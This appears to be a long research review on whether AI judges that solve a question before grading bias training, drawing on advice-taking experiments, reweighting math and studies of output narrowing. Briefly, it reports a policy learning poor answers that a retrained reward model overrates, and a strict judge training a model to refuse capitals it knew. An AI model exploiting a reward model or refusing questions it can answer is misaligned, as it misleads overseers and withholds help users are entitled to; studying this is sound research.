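None of this separates having an opinion from committing to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, came closer with three experiments in which people estimated the calories in common foods. In the first, 34 students saw the name of a food, wrote down an estimate, and then saw five other people's estimates. Another 33 saw only a letter in place of the name, so they couldn't form their own opinion, and then saw six estimates from people who had known the food. Both groups then gave a final estimate.

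In the second experiment, participants did not write a first estimate. Those who knew the food saw its name and six other people's estimates together. The third experiment was similar but used five estimates. The table gives the average error in calories.

| Experiment | What participants who knew the food did | Their error | Error of those who didn't know the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote an estimate, then saw others | 76.2 | 66.0 |
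| 2 | Saw others' estimates straight away | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| 3 | Saw others' estimates straight away | 78.2 | 63.9 |

In every experiment, people did better when they did not know what the food was. In the first experiment, people who knew the food started with an average error of 91.2, so the advice helped them, but they kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. They ended up about as accurate as the average of two randomly chosen estimates, although they could see six. Averaging all the estimates on the screen would have reduced the error to between 54 and 58 in each experiment.

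The first two rows give the most useful comparison for solve-first grading. Participants who knew the food were about equally inaccurate whether they had written down an estimate (76.2) or not (76.0). This is not a clean test, because the figures come from separate experiments and the second group saw one more outside estimate. Still, there is no sign that writing down an answer added to the harm of having an opinion.

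Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form a mental estimate as soon as they can and then favour answers close to it. They doubt that a wish to stay consistent explains the result, since participants answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy. Their account resembles the latent-solver model of AI judges, in which the judge solves the question whether or not it writes the solution down.

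But the finding may not carry over to language models. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, AI judges relied much more on their own solutions once these were in the grading prompt. Writing an opinion down would change little for people if they carry it into the judgment anyway.

The third experiment also tested a different order, in which participants estimated the calories in an unnamed food, then learned what it was and could revise their estimates. About 80% of the estimates changed, but the average error changed little, from 63.9 to 66.2, and stayed well below the 78.2 of those who had known the food from the start. Participants did not realize that not knowing the food had helped them. Their confidence of being within 15% of the right answer rose from 44% to 60% when they learned the name.

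Some evidence suggests that the same thing happens with choices. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) in which people who had first chosen one of three options made poorer use of other group members' opinions. This task is closer than calorie estimation to choosing between two candidate answers.

### An answer people believe is theirs

One common explanation for this is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for anyone else's, which would make discounting advice partly sensible. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* by deceiving people about which answer was theirs.

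In their second experiment, 100 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers beside one supposedly from another participant. On two questions, the researchers presented the participant's real answer as the other person's, and presented an answer the participant had given for a different country as their answer to the current question. Of the 100 people, 84 reported noticing nothing.

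If people favoured their own answers because they remembered good reasons for them, these 84 should have moved most of the way to the "advice". They moved only 26% of the way, not much more than the 20% on ordinary questions. They had largely rejected the answer they gave a few minutes earlier in favour of one they only believed was theirs. A later group, told to answer as quickly as possible, moved 22% of the way on switched questions, so people don't seem to need time to think up a defence.

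AI judges showed a similar pattern in the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, where an "own" label raised scores regardless of who had made the selection. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to be wary of information from others, whose interests may differ from theirs, and they add that trust in the adviser or a good argument can overcome this wariness. Language models have no such evolutionary history, so the cause is probably different for them.

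### When forming a view first protects

In the calorie experiments, forming an opinion early seemed to be a disadvantage, but the other people's estimates were useful and came in groups. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) gave participants a single piece of advice and varied when they saw it. In one of the experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* summarises, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Half guessed before seeing the advice, and the rest saw the advice before the photograph.

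The advice was the median of other people's guesses. Even so, people who saw it before guessing trusted it less and tended to settle on a number slightly above or below it. Those who had already guessed were more confident in the advice when it was close to their guess and tended to ignore it when it was far from their guess.

In another experiment, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was bad. It might put a 40-year-old man's age at 20 or 60. People who saw such advice before guessing were pulled towards it. Those who guessed first were less affected and more accurate overall. Both groups did better than people with no advice.

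These results seem to conflict with the third calorie experiment, where people did well by looking at other estimates first. The number of estimates may explain the difference. Someone who sees five figures can notice when one is far from the rest, but someone who sees only one can compare it only with their own judgment. An AI judge that grades a single answer is in the same position.

Forensic scientists use the same reasoning. Crime-scene fingerprints are often smudged, and an examiner with the suspect's clear print alongside may begin to see matching details in the smudge. In a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, the examiner records the features of the crime-scene trace before seeing the suspect's sample. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that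 the examiners had read details from Mayfield's print into the crime-scene print. In Zheng and colleagues' test, candidates' solutions misled GPT-4 in a similar way.

Medicine uses independent second readings for a similar reason. In many breast-screening programmes, two readers examine the same images. A second reader who knows that the first found nothing may look less carefully, so separate readings give a better chance of catching a missed tumour. If the readers disagree, they can discuss the case or ask a third reader to decide. In solve-first grading, when the two answers conflict, the judge decides which is right even though it wrote one of them.

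Advisers' independence is also easy to lose. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), Reif, Larrick and Soll found that mentioning one's own view when asking for advice leads advisers to share the asker's errors, which makes averaging less useful. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), they argue that people are more likely to mention their view if they think the decision through before asking.

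An early opinion therefore makes people harder to mislead and harder to correct. Someone who ignores any answer far from their own will reject the claim that a 40-year-old is 60 if their first guess was good, but may reject the correct age if it was bad. Which effect matters more depends on how many of the other answers are right. Suppose a marker accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones without solving the question, but 80% and 20% after solving it. With 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, solving first cuts the marker's errors from 30 to 20. With 90 right and 10 wrong, it raises them from 14 to 20. If a judge behaved like this marker, solving first would help most early in training, when the policy model made many mistakes, and could add errors once most of its answers were right.

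### From estimates to marking

The weight of advice measures how far participants revised their own estimates after seeing the adviser's, not how they would have graded the adviser's estimate. A participant could think that estimate reasonable and still prefer their own.

The advice in these experiments was also just a number. A written solution includes its working, which a marker can check line by line, and arguments help overcome people's resistance to advice. Experiments with quantity estimates may therefore overstate how often a marker would dismiss a correct solution. In most marking, averaging the answers doesn't help either. If one person says the area of a triangle is 0 and another says 3, the marker has to decide who is right rather than settle on 1.5.

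The nearest evidence on essays and other open-ended work suggests people are less stubborn there. Bailey and colleagues found that when participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they gave advice an average weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions, compared with 0.35 on questions with a definite answer. People may give way more easily when they don't expect a single right answer. However, these were numerical judgments, such as ratings and stock forecasts, and a preference for one's own writing style could behave differently.

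A marker's own solution seems most likely to do harm when a pupil uses a correct but unusual method. For example, a teacher who has just found the area of the MT-Bench triangle with the coordinate formula may hesitate over a pupil who uses its right angle instead. To test this, researchers could have some teachers solve the problems before marking and others start marking at once. The scripts would include correct answers by the usual method, correct answers by an unusual one, and wrong answers with plausible working. If the advice experiments are a good guide, teachers who solve first should catch more of the wrong answers but also reject more of the unusual correct ones.

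## How could a small preference narrow a model's outputs over training generations?

When a judge's grades are used to train a model, even a slight preference for a familiar method can change what the model writes. The change can build up if the preference acts in every round and each trained model becomes the starting point for the next. If every round instead stays anchored to the original model, the outputs shift once and don't move further. Both results are mathematical and assume simplified conditions, so they show what a preference could do, not how large its effect is in practice.

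### The reweighting formula

Developers usually train a policy model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from the model it started as. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if they haven't moved, and β sets the price of moving. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard solution:

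π_new(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

- x is the question and y is one possible answer.
- π_start(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π_new(y | x) is the probability after training.
- r(x, y) is the reward the judge gives the answer.
- β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β gives the reward more influence.
- Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

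The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes it as tilting the starting model by the reward. When we compare two answers, A and B, the constant Z cancels:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Only the difference in reward, measured in units of β, matters. The formula assumes that training finds the best possible trade-off, which real training only approaches.

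### Ten rounds of a small bonus

In an example with invented numbers, a model writes travel articles in two equally good styles, A and B, and uses each half the time. The judge always writes its own article in style A and gives other articles in that style a bonus of 0.2β.

After one round, the odds of style A rise from 1 to exp(0.2), or 1.22, so it has 55% of the articles. If the developers start the next round from the trained model and keep the same judge, the odds rise by a factor of 1.22 again. After five rounds, the odds are exp(1), or 2.72, and style A's share is 73%. After ten, they are exp(2), or 7.39, and its share is 88%. By then, the chance that two randomly picked articles differ in style has fallen from 50% to 21%.

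The table shows style A's share under this and other conditions.

| Condition | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trained model becomes the next starting model | 55% | 73% | 88% | Approaches 100% |
| Every round keeps the original model as its anchor | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| As in the first row, but a tenth of the training data is human writing | 54% | 67% | 75% | 79% |
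| As in the first row, but half of the training data is human writing | 52% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| An outside check removes the bonus | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(The human writing is half in each style. In those two rows, the new model is a weighted average of the human data and the reweighted model outputs.)

Whether a bonus is small depends on β as well as on the judge. Under the usual model of preferences, a reward difference of 0.2 means the judge picks style A in 55% of direct comparisons with style B. That is close to the 7-point family preference Awuni and colleagues measured. With β = 1, this judge produces the figures in the table. With β = 0.1, one of the values Xiao and colleagues tried, the same judge raises style A's share to 88% in a single round.

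### Fewer wrong answers or fewer good ones

A developer may want a model's outputs to become less varied. Suppose a model is asked for the area of the MT-Bench triangle, which is 3. It gets the right answer with the coordinate formula 40% of the time and by noticing the right angle 20% of the time, and it is wrong the other 40%. If the judge rewards only correctness and training removes the wrong answers, the two methods keep their two-to-one ratio and end up at 67% and 33%. The outputs are less varied, but only because the wrong answers are gone.

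*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in training with a KL penalty, answers that share the top reward keep their starting proportions.

If the judge solved the problem with the coordinate formula and gives that method a bonus of 0.2β in each of ten rounds, the ratio of coordinate-formula answers to right-angle answers grows from 2 to 14.8, and the right-angle method falls to 6% of the correct answers. The ratio between equally good answers can separate the two cases, but a measure of overall variety can't, because it would fall in both.

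### A fixed starting model

Anchoring training to the original model limits how far a judge's preference can move the outputs, but also preserves any imbalance in that model. Xiao and colleagues show that this imbalance can suppress minority preferences even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

They illustrate this with a request to suggest a drink. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the starting model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by the human preferences. Coffee gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and tea gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the trained model still suggests coffee 86% of the time. If the starting model almost never suggests tea, neither will the trained model, an outcome Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. This seems to be a practical risk. When they sampled pairs of responses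 from Llama-2-7B, the model often assigned one response a vastly higher probability, perhaps because longer responses have much lower probabilities. The reward model's preferences were far more even.

The starting model causes this loss, since the judge has no bias. Dropping the penalty would not help, because maximising reward also narrows the outputs. If 51% of people prefer one answer and the reward reflects this, a model that only maximises reward gives that answer every time.

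Two more papers trace the problem to the training goal. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to make a narrow set of outputs optimal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that policies trained to maximise average reward collapse onto a few outcomes even when others are of comparable quality, and that too little exploration or too weak a penalty is only part of the reason. A model that always gives the same one of two equally good answers earns the same average reward as a model that gives both, so the training goal does not favour keeping the second answer.

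Penalizing a model for moving away from a fixed starting model protects against the worst outcome of an unreliable judge. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a checker that makes mistakes. Without the penalty, wrong answers either die out or take over completely, depending on how reliable the checker is. With it, the shares of right and wrong answers settle at a stable mixture. Even a tiny penalty prevents a complete takeover, but a very weak one can leave almost every answer wrong.

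### Repeated selection

The table's first row, where each model starts from the last, has a close counterpart outside reward training. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when people pick their favourite outputs and developers train the next model on the picks. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and the ones users enlarge have ended up in a public dataset.

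Their model assumes that users choose among K outputs with probability proportional to exp(reward), that the reward never changes, and that the next model reproduces the distribution of picks exactly. Training uses only the picks, not the reward values, but when K is large, each round still multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward) and rescales, as in the reweighting formula. After t rounds, the result is the same as one round of reward training with β = 1/t. This is why ten rounds with β = 1 and one round with β = 0.1 both gave 88% in the two-style example.

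Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward keeps rising until only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions relative to one another as at the start. Selection therefore narrows the outputs, and the judge's preferences determine which ones remain. A style that earns even slightly less reward than another eventually disappears, so two styles can both survive only if they earn exactly the same reward.

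The preference can be unintended. In one experiment, researchers generated small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, and favoured those that a classifier was most confident about. The reward didn't specify any kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the proportions of each kind became more uneven as training went on. A judge that favours predictable text could have the same effect, even if nobody asked it to assess style.

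A chain of models can also narrow without any reward. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) borrows a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Every model starts with the same prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any examples. A hypothesis can be an explicit rule or something looser, such as a way of writing. Each model studies its predecessor's examples, adopts the most probable hypothesis, and writes examples for its successor. After enough generations, the chain settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours. If two hypotheses are equally good but one starts out slightly more likely, the chain loses the other.

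This narrowing comes from self-imitation and depends on each generation adopting its single most probable hypothesis, which is a strong assumption for a language model that samples its answers. The tendency still appeared in experiments where a model invented acronyms over several rounds, each time imitating its own previous batch. In one condition, the share of acronyms that were common words rose from 20% (4 of 20) to about 94%. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends this account from examples in a prompt to models whose weights change in training. According to the paper, passing on a large sample (50,000 passages) slows the amplification of bias but doesn't eliminate it.

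Ren and colleagues also tested a loop with an AI judge. Llama-2-7B wrote several responses to each prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training moved Llama towards the top-ranked ones. The responses got longer from round to round. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while the responses remained helpful, which shows that the judge's criteria influenced how the outputs changed.

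### A judge that changes with the model

In the two-style example, the judge always writes in style A. If developers instead build each new judge from the latest policy model, the judge's own answers will change along with the policy's.

Suppose the policy writes in style A 60% of the time, and a solve-first judge built from it does the same. The judge gives a bonus of 0.2β to any article in the style it has just used. The bonus averages 0.12β for style A and 0.08β for style B, an advantage of 0.04β for A. If the developers use this same judge in every round, A's share rises from 60% to 69% after ten rounds and 77% after twenty. If they rebuild the judge from the policy after every round, the advantage grows with A's share, which reaches 73% after ten rounds and 91% after twenty.

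If the two styles are split exactly evenly, neither has an advantage and the split stays the same. But this balance is unstable, because any chance lead produces a bonus that enlarges it. The style that happens to be ahead at the start therefore wins.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove a similar result for human users whose preferences drift towards what a model shows them. Users choose among the model's outputs, developers train the next model only on those choices, and the users' preferences then move towards the new model's average output. Any possible output can become the only one the model produces. If an output already dominates and preferences are close enough to it, both the model and the users' preferences converge on it. Selection and the shift in preferences together cause the narrowing.

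In the main experiment with the same ten kinds of picture, a preference for airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Starting with a preference for cats produced mostly cats. These runs illustrate lock-in, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of changing tastes, because the users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. A fixed preference would probably have had almost the same effect.

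*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which a single model serves as both policy and judge. The paper represents the judge's reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. After each round, the trained model becomes the next judge and the next starting point. With enough data and rounds, the model puts nearly all its probability on its own most likely answer, even if it began with little confidence in any answer.

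Fu and colleagues argue that self-rewarding succeeds because this makes the model stable and consistent. Their proof assumes that one answer is always clearly the most likely, but not that this answer is correct. Convergence is useful on a mathematics problem that the model usually gets right, but on a request for a travel article it would replace thousands of good articles with one. The proof also leaves out any written reference answer or separate assessment of quality, so it describes an extreme form of self-grading.

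Retraining a judge model can reinforce its errors as well as its preferences. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a reward model that developers retrain on the policy's outputs. The policy learns to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those answers strengthens the errors that led to the high scores.

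### Outside checks

An outside check stops the drift in the two-style example only if it removes the bonus. Suppose a program awards one point for a correct answer, and the judge's style bonus is added to that point. This favors correct answers over incorrect ones, but correct answers in both styles earn the point, so the difference between their scores is still 0.2β and style A's share grows as before.

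Ren and colleagues found a pattern like this. Their models inferred which objects switch on a light and passed examples down a chain of 20 generations. The researchers named one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen, which made the models favor rules in which the screen was off. Two rules fitted all eight starting examples, one that required the screen to be off and one that didn't.

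| Model | Examples explained, no check | Examples explained, outside check | Runs ending with the screen off, no check | Runs ending with the screen off, outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 4.8 of 8 | 7.7 of 8 | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 5.6 of 8 | 7.4 of 8 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 of 8 | 7.5 of 8 | 90% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 of 8 | 6.5 of 8 | 20% | 30% |

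The outside check made every model's final rule more accurate, but it left the planted preference in place. Accuracy improved less when the models checked their own rules. Ren and colleagues wanted the preference to survive in this experiment, but its survival would be a problem for a developer who wanted to keep both rules.

A check can also be biased. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setup in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and a new model trains on the accepted items. The paper proves its results for linear regression, where the task is to estimate a set of numbers with one true value. The verifier has its own estimate of these numbers and accepts an item if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. This is much like a solve-first judge that accepts answers near its own.

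At first, filtering can improve the model because it removes random errors. But if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model's estimate eventually converges on the verifier's. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A model whose estimate starts at 14 improves as it moves toward 11, while one that starts at 10.2 gets worse. A more lenient verifier slows the process but doesn't change the value it converges on.

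In this theory, repeated selection brings the model to a final error determined by the verifier's bias. If the verifier is right, convergence is what the developer wants. The task has only one true answer, so the proof doesn't show what happens to equally good alternatives. Yi and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits gives some evidence. They started from a generator trained on 500 real images, and filtering its output over 40 rounds made its digits much more realistic. It still fell short of a generator trained on 60,000 real images, which they attribute partly to the verifier rejecting the kinds of image that were harder to generate.

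### Fresh human data

Including human writing in every training round keeps the model's proportions of styles closer to those in human writing. In the two-style example, style A levels off at 79% when a tenth of each round's data is human writing, and at 55% when half is.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that training partly on human data can keep the model within a fixed distance of the human distribution while the average reward rises above its starting level. The guarantee applies only if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. With four outputs to choose from, it requires more than three quarters of the data to be human. Less human data may be enough in practice. When they rewarded the classifier's confidence and took a third of the data from selected outputs, the proportions of the ten kinds of picture stayed roughly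 even.

Human data can also prevent lock-in when preferences change with the model. Wei and colleagues show that with enough human data, the model and its users reach the same final state from any starting point. If a user's chance of choosing an output is proportional to exp(reward), with rewards between −1 and 1, their proof requires model outputs to make up less than 0.3% of the training data. In their experiment, 90% real pictures was enough to keep the proportions close to even from both the airplane and the cat starting points, although users' choices were much more sensitive to reward than in this calculation.

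Mixing in human data helps only to the extent that the data contain the alternatives worth keeping. If 90% of the human travel articles were in style A, adding them would pull the model towards style A even with a fair judge. The amount of human data also matters when the selection is strongly biased. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested deliberately manipulated selection and found that a limited share of real data did not counteract it.

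## Has such narrowing been measured, and is the judge its cause?

Researchers have measured narrowing many times, but nobody appears to have tested whether having the judge write its own answer first makes it worse. Experiments that swap one judge for another show that a policy model adopts the judge's preferences, including its doubts about whole categories of questions. Models also narrow without a judge when they are trained on model-written text. In Olmo 3, a model family with a public record of every training stage, this kind of training caused the largest drop in diversity.

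### Measuring variety

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to the same prompt. A researcher can count the different words and phrases, measure how far apart the answers are in meaning, or sort them by idea and count the ideas. These measures of diversity often give conflicting results.

Variety in wording is the easiest kind to count, but counting words alone can miss a narrowing in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applies several measures of diversity to Olmo 3. On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the starting model to 0.80 in the version trained to reason at length, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

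To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Similarity is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. It is hard to know what similarity to expect from answers that really do differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a median similarity of 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts. The median was 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore only slightly higher than that of different ideas on the same prompt, though it is far higher than that of answers to unrelated prompts.

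Counting ideas avoids embeddings. If p is the share of answers that use each idea, then

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

The effective number of ideas is 3 when three ideas are equally common. Schaeffer's group had Claude Fable 5 label what time was compared to in 750 answers from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the effective number was 6.2. But 133 of the answers offered several metaphors or none, and without those the effective number fell to 1.9, so it depends heavily on what the researcher accepts as one answer.

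Positions on contested questions are even harder to measure. Karouzos and colleagues tested the reasoning version of Olmo on PRISM, a collection of value-laden conversations, using a classifier that detects contradictions between answers. The model's answers lost 78% of their variety of meaning, yet they still contradicted each other more than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing several views or was just incoherent.

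Measuring narrowing requires no baseline when the correct spread of answers is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts on which a model should choose every option equally often. More than 94% of calls gave the same option, which the paper attributes to instruction tuning.

Variety also falls when a model stops making mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone. The share of the loss of variety that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on the two programming tests.

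A judge that supplies the reward in training is a poor measure of the training's effects. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), a Qwen judge rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems in different ways. Variety still fell, by 18% as measured by the Qwen judge and by 38% as measured by a GPT judge not used in the training.

### Similar answers from different models

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues reported that training on human preferences made a model's answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also compared models with each other. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from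 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated developers.

Schaeffer and colleagues found about the lower end of that range for answers with different ideas, so much of the resemblance comes from answering the same prompt. The shared prompt doesn't explain all of it, because 61% of Jiang's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even with settings meant to increase variety, compared with 20–32% of the different-idea pairs. Neither group has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that usually does the same may be accurately reproducing human habits. Schaeffer's group tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

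Jiang and colleagues also compared scores from six reward models and four judges with the average of 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. The scores followed the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality, and when the raters disagreed. The researchers argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which would teach a policy model to overvalue one of them.

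A judge could plausibly cause narrowing this way, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Correlations fall when the answers in a sample differ less in quality, even if the judge is no worse. Jiang and colleagues also did not train a model on these scores, and they do not establish what causes the resemblance.

### Causes that need no judge

Karouzos and colleagues could trace Olmo 3's losses in variety to particular training stages because its developer publishes a copy of the model after each one. In the first stage, the model imitates written examples. In the second, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The third is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the starting model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

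| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think was trained to imitate examples from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and regained some variety after training on examples from a wider mix of sources. This suggests that imitating a few models was the main cause of the narrowing, although the two versions' training data differed in several ways.

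A judge may have contributed to Instruct's loss of variety in the second stage, because that stage added pairs that a GPT model had judged. But Think had little variety left to lose by then, so comparing Instruct's −23 with Think's −4 can't isolate the judge's effect.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, trained a Llama model on reviews from a machine-learning conference and had it write new ones. They then trained successors on mixtures of its reviews and official ones, varying only the share of AI reviews. Three reviews of the same paper were 11% more similar when the successor was trained only on AI reviews than when it was trained only on official ones. With only AI reviews, the share of papers rated 6 also rose from 33% to 40%, while the share rated 3 fell from 20% to 11%. A second round of training on AI reviews narrowed the output further if the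 first had included them too. Nobody graded the reviews in this experiment, so imitating AI reviews was enough to cause the narrowing.

Imitation does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start with more variety than the target data, and that training on examples can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

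The training objective can narrow a model too, as the previous section showed mathematically, but the measurements are mixed. Instruct's reinforcement stage removed 37% of the original variety on school mathematics, where the reward depended on checkable answers. RL-Zero kept almost all of its variety on average, though the amount depended on the reward. It kept 99% when rewarded for following instructions and 88% when rewarded for working code. RL-Zero was much less accurate than the other two versions, so it may have kept its variety partly by learning less.

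Human raters are another possible source of narrowing. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to prefer text that a language model considers likely, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned human preferences perfectly would learn this preference too, so it could narrow a policy model's output without favoring its own answers. In response, Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks a model for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities and then picks among them (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

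Shared training data is the least tested explanation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may train their models on overlapping sources or on text written by each other's models, but cannot check this because the training sets are proprietary.

### Models that grade themselves for several rounds

The early experiments on self-grading measured the quality of answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained a model on its own grades, and human raters preferred its answers more strongly after each of three rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), however, a Llama model that judged its own answers had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 20.3% after one round, 21.8% after two and 16.9% after three. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall. *DIVE* (2025) measured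 variety, and found that ordinary self-improvement fell further behind a version designed to preserve variety with each round. The gap could have widened because ordinary self-improvement reduced variety or because the other version increased it.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tracked style more closely, using 101 features. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each of a set of moral dilemmas from classic novels. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training favoured the winners. Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, its use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by one standard deviation. Of the features that changed consistently, half had a clear link to the reward, and 82% of that half moved in the rewarded direction. The style shifted in much the same way whether the model argued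 as a Kantian or as a utilitarian.

So the policy moved towards what its judge rewarded. The arguments could all have become more forceful while staying as different from one another as before, so this change in average style doesn't establish a loss of variety. Every run also used the policy as its own judge, so the runs don't show whether a fixed judge would have produced the same style. The judge changed during training too. On a separate set of human arguments, the share of pairs on which it reached no stable verdict rose from 34% to 47%.

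### Experiments that changed the judge

*Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the scoring rubric fixed and changed only the model that applied it. After training, scores on a medical test ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge, up from 0.257, so the choice of judge mattered about as much as the training. Training with several of the judges also made answers much longer. But the judge alone doesn't determine the style. With one judge, answers averaged 2,930 characters when training adjusted the whole model and 1,058 when it adjusted only a small set of added weights, though the reward was almost the same.

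Yue and Vance (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a judge can narrow a model's range of answers in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they taught small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, and different graders decided which answers were correct.

One strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that a Llama model gave, among 750 training questions, about the capitals of former states such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training, Llama refused 98% of the former capitals it had known, on questions not used in training. It had not forgotten them, because when the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. In as strong a causal test as any in this literature, the researchers also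 set the 12 verdicts by hand, at a more lenient setting, and changed nothing else. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 answers passed and 90% when all 12 failed.

Mistakes about single answers spread far less. On training questions, judges accepted their own student's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. If this holds elsewhere, a judge that wrongly calculates the area of the MT-Bench triangle as 0 may teach a model that answer without making it worse at other geometry questions. An error in a method, such as habitually getting a sign wrong, might spread more easily than a wrong fact.

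Yue and Vance also tested something close to grading a model against its own answer. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model, and if at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Training on this key earned a true reward only 0.2 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than training on the real key. The models refused 9% and 11% of the former capitals they had known, compared with 0% and 2% with the real key. A judge that saw a correct reference caused no such refusals. In this experiment, a self-generated standard did much less harm than a strict judge with no reference. However, the self-generated standard was applied by matching short answers, without a judge.

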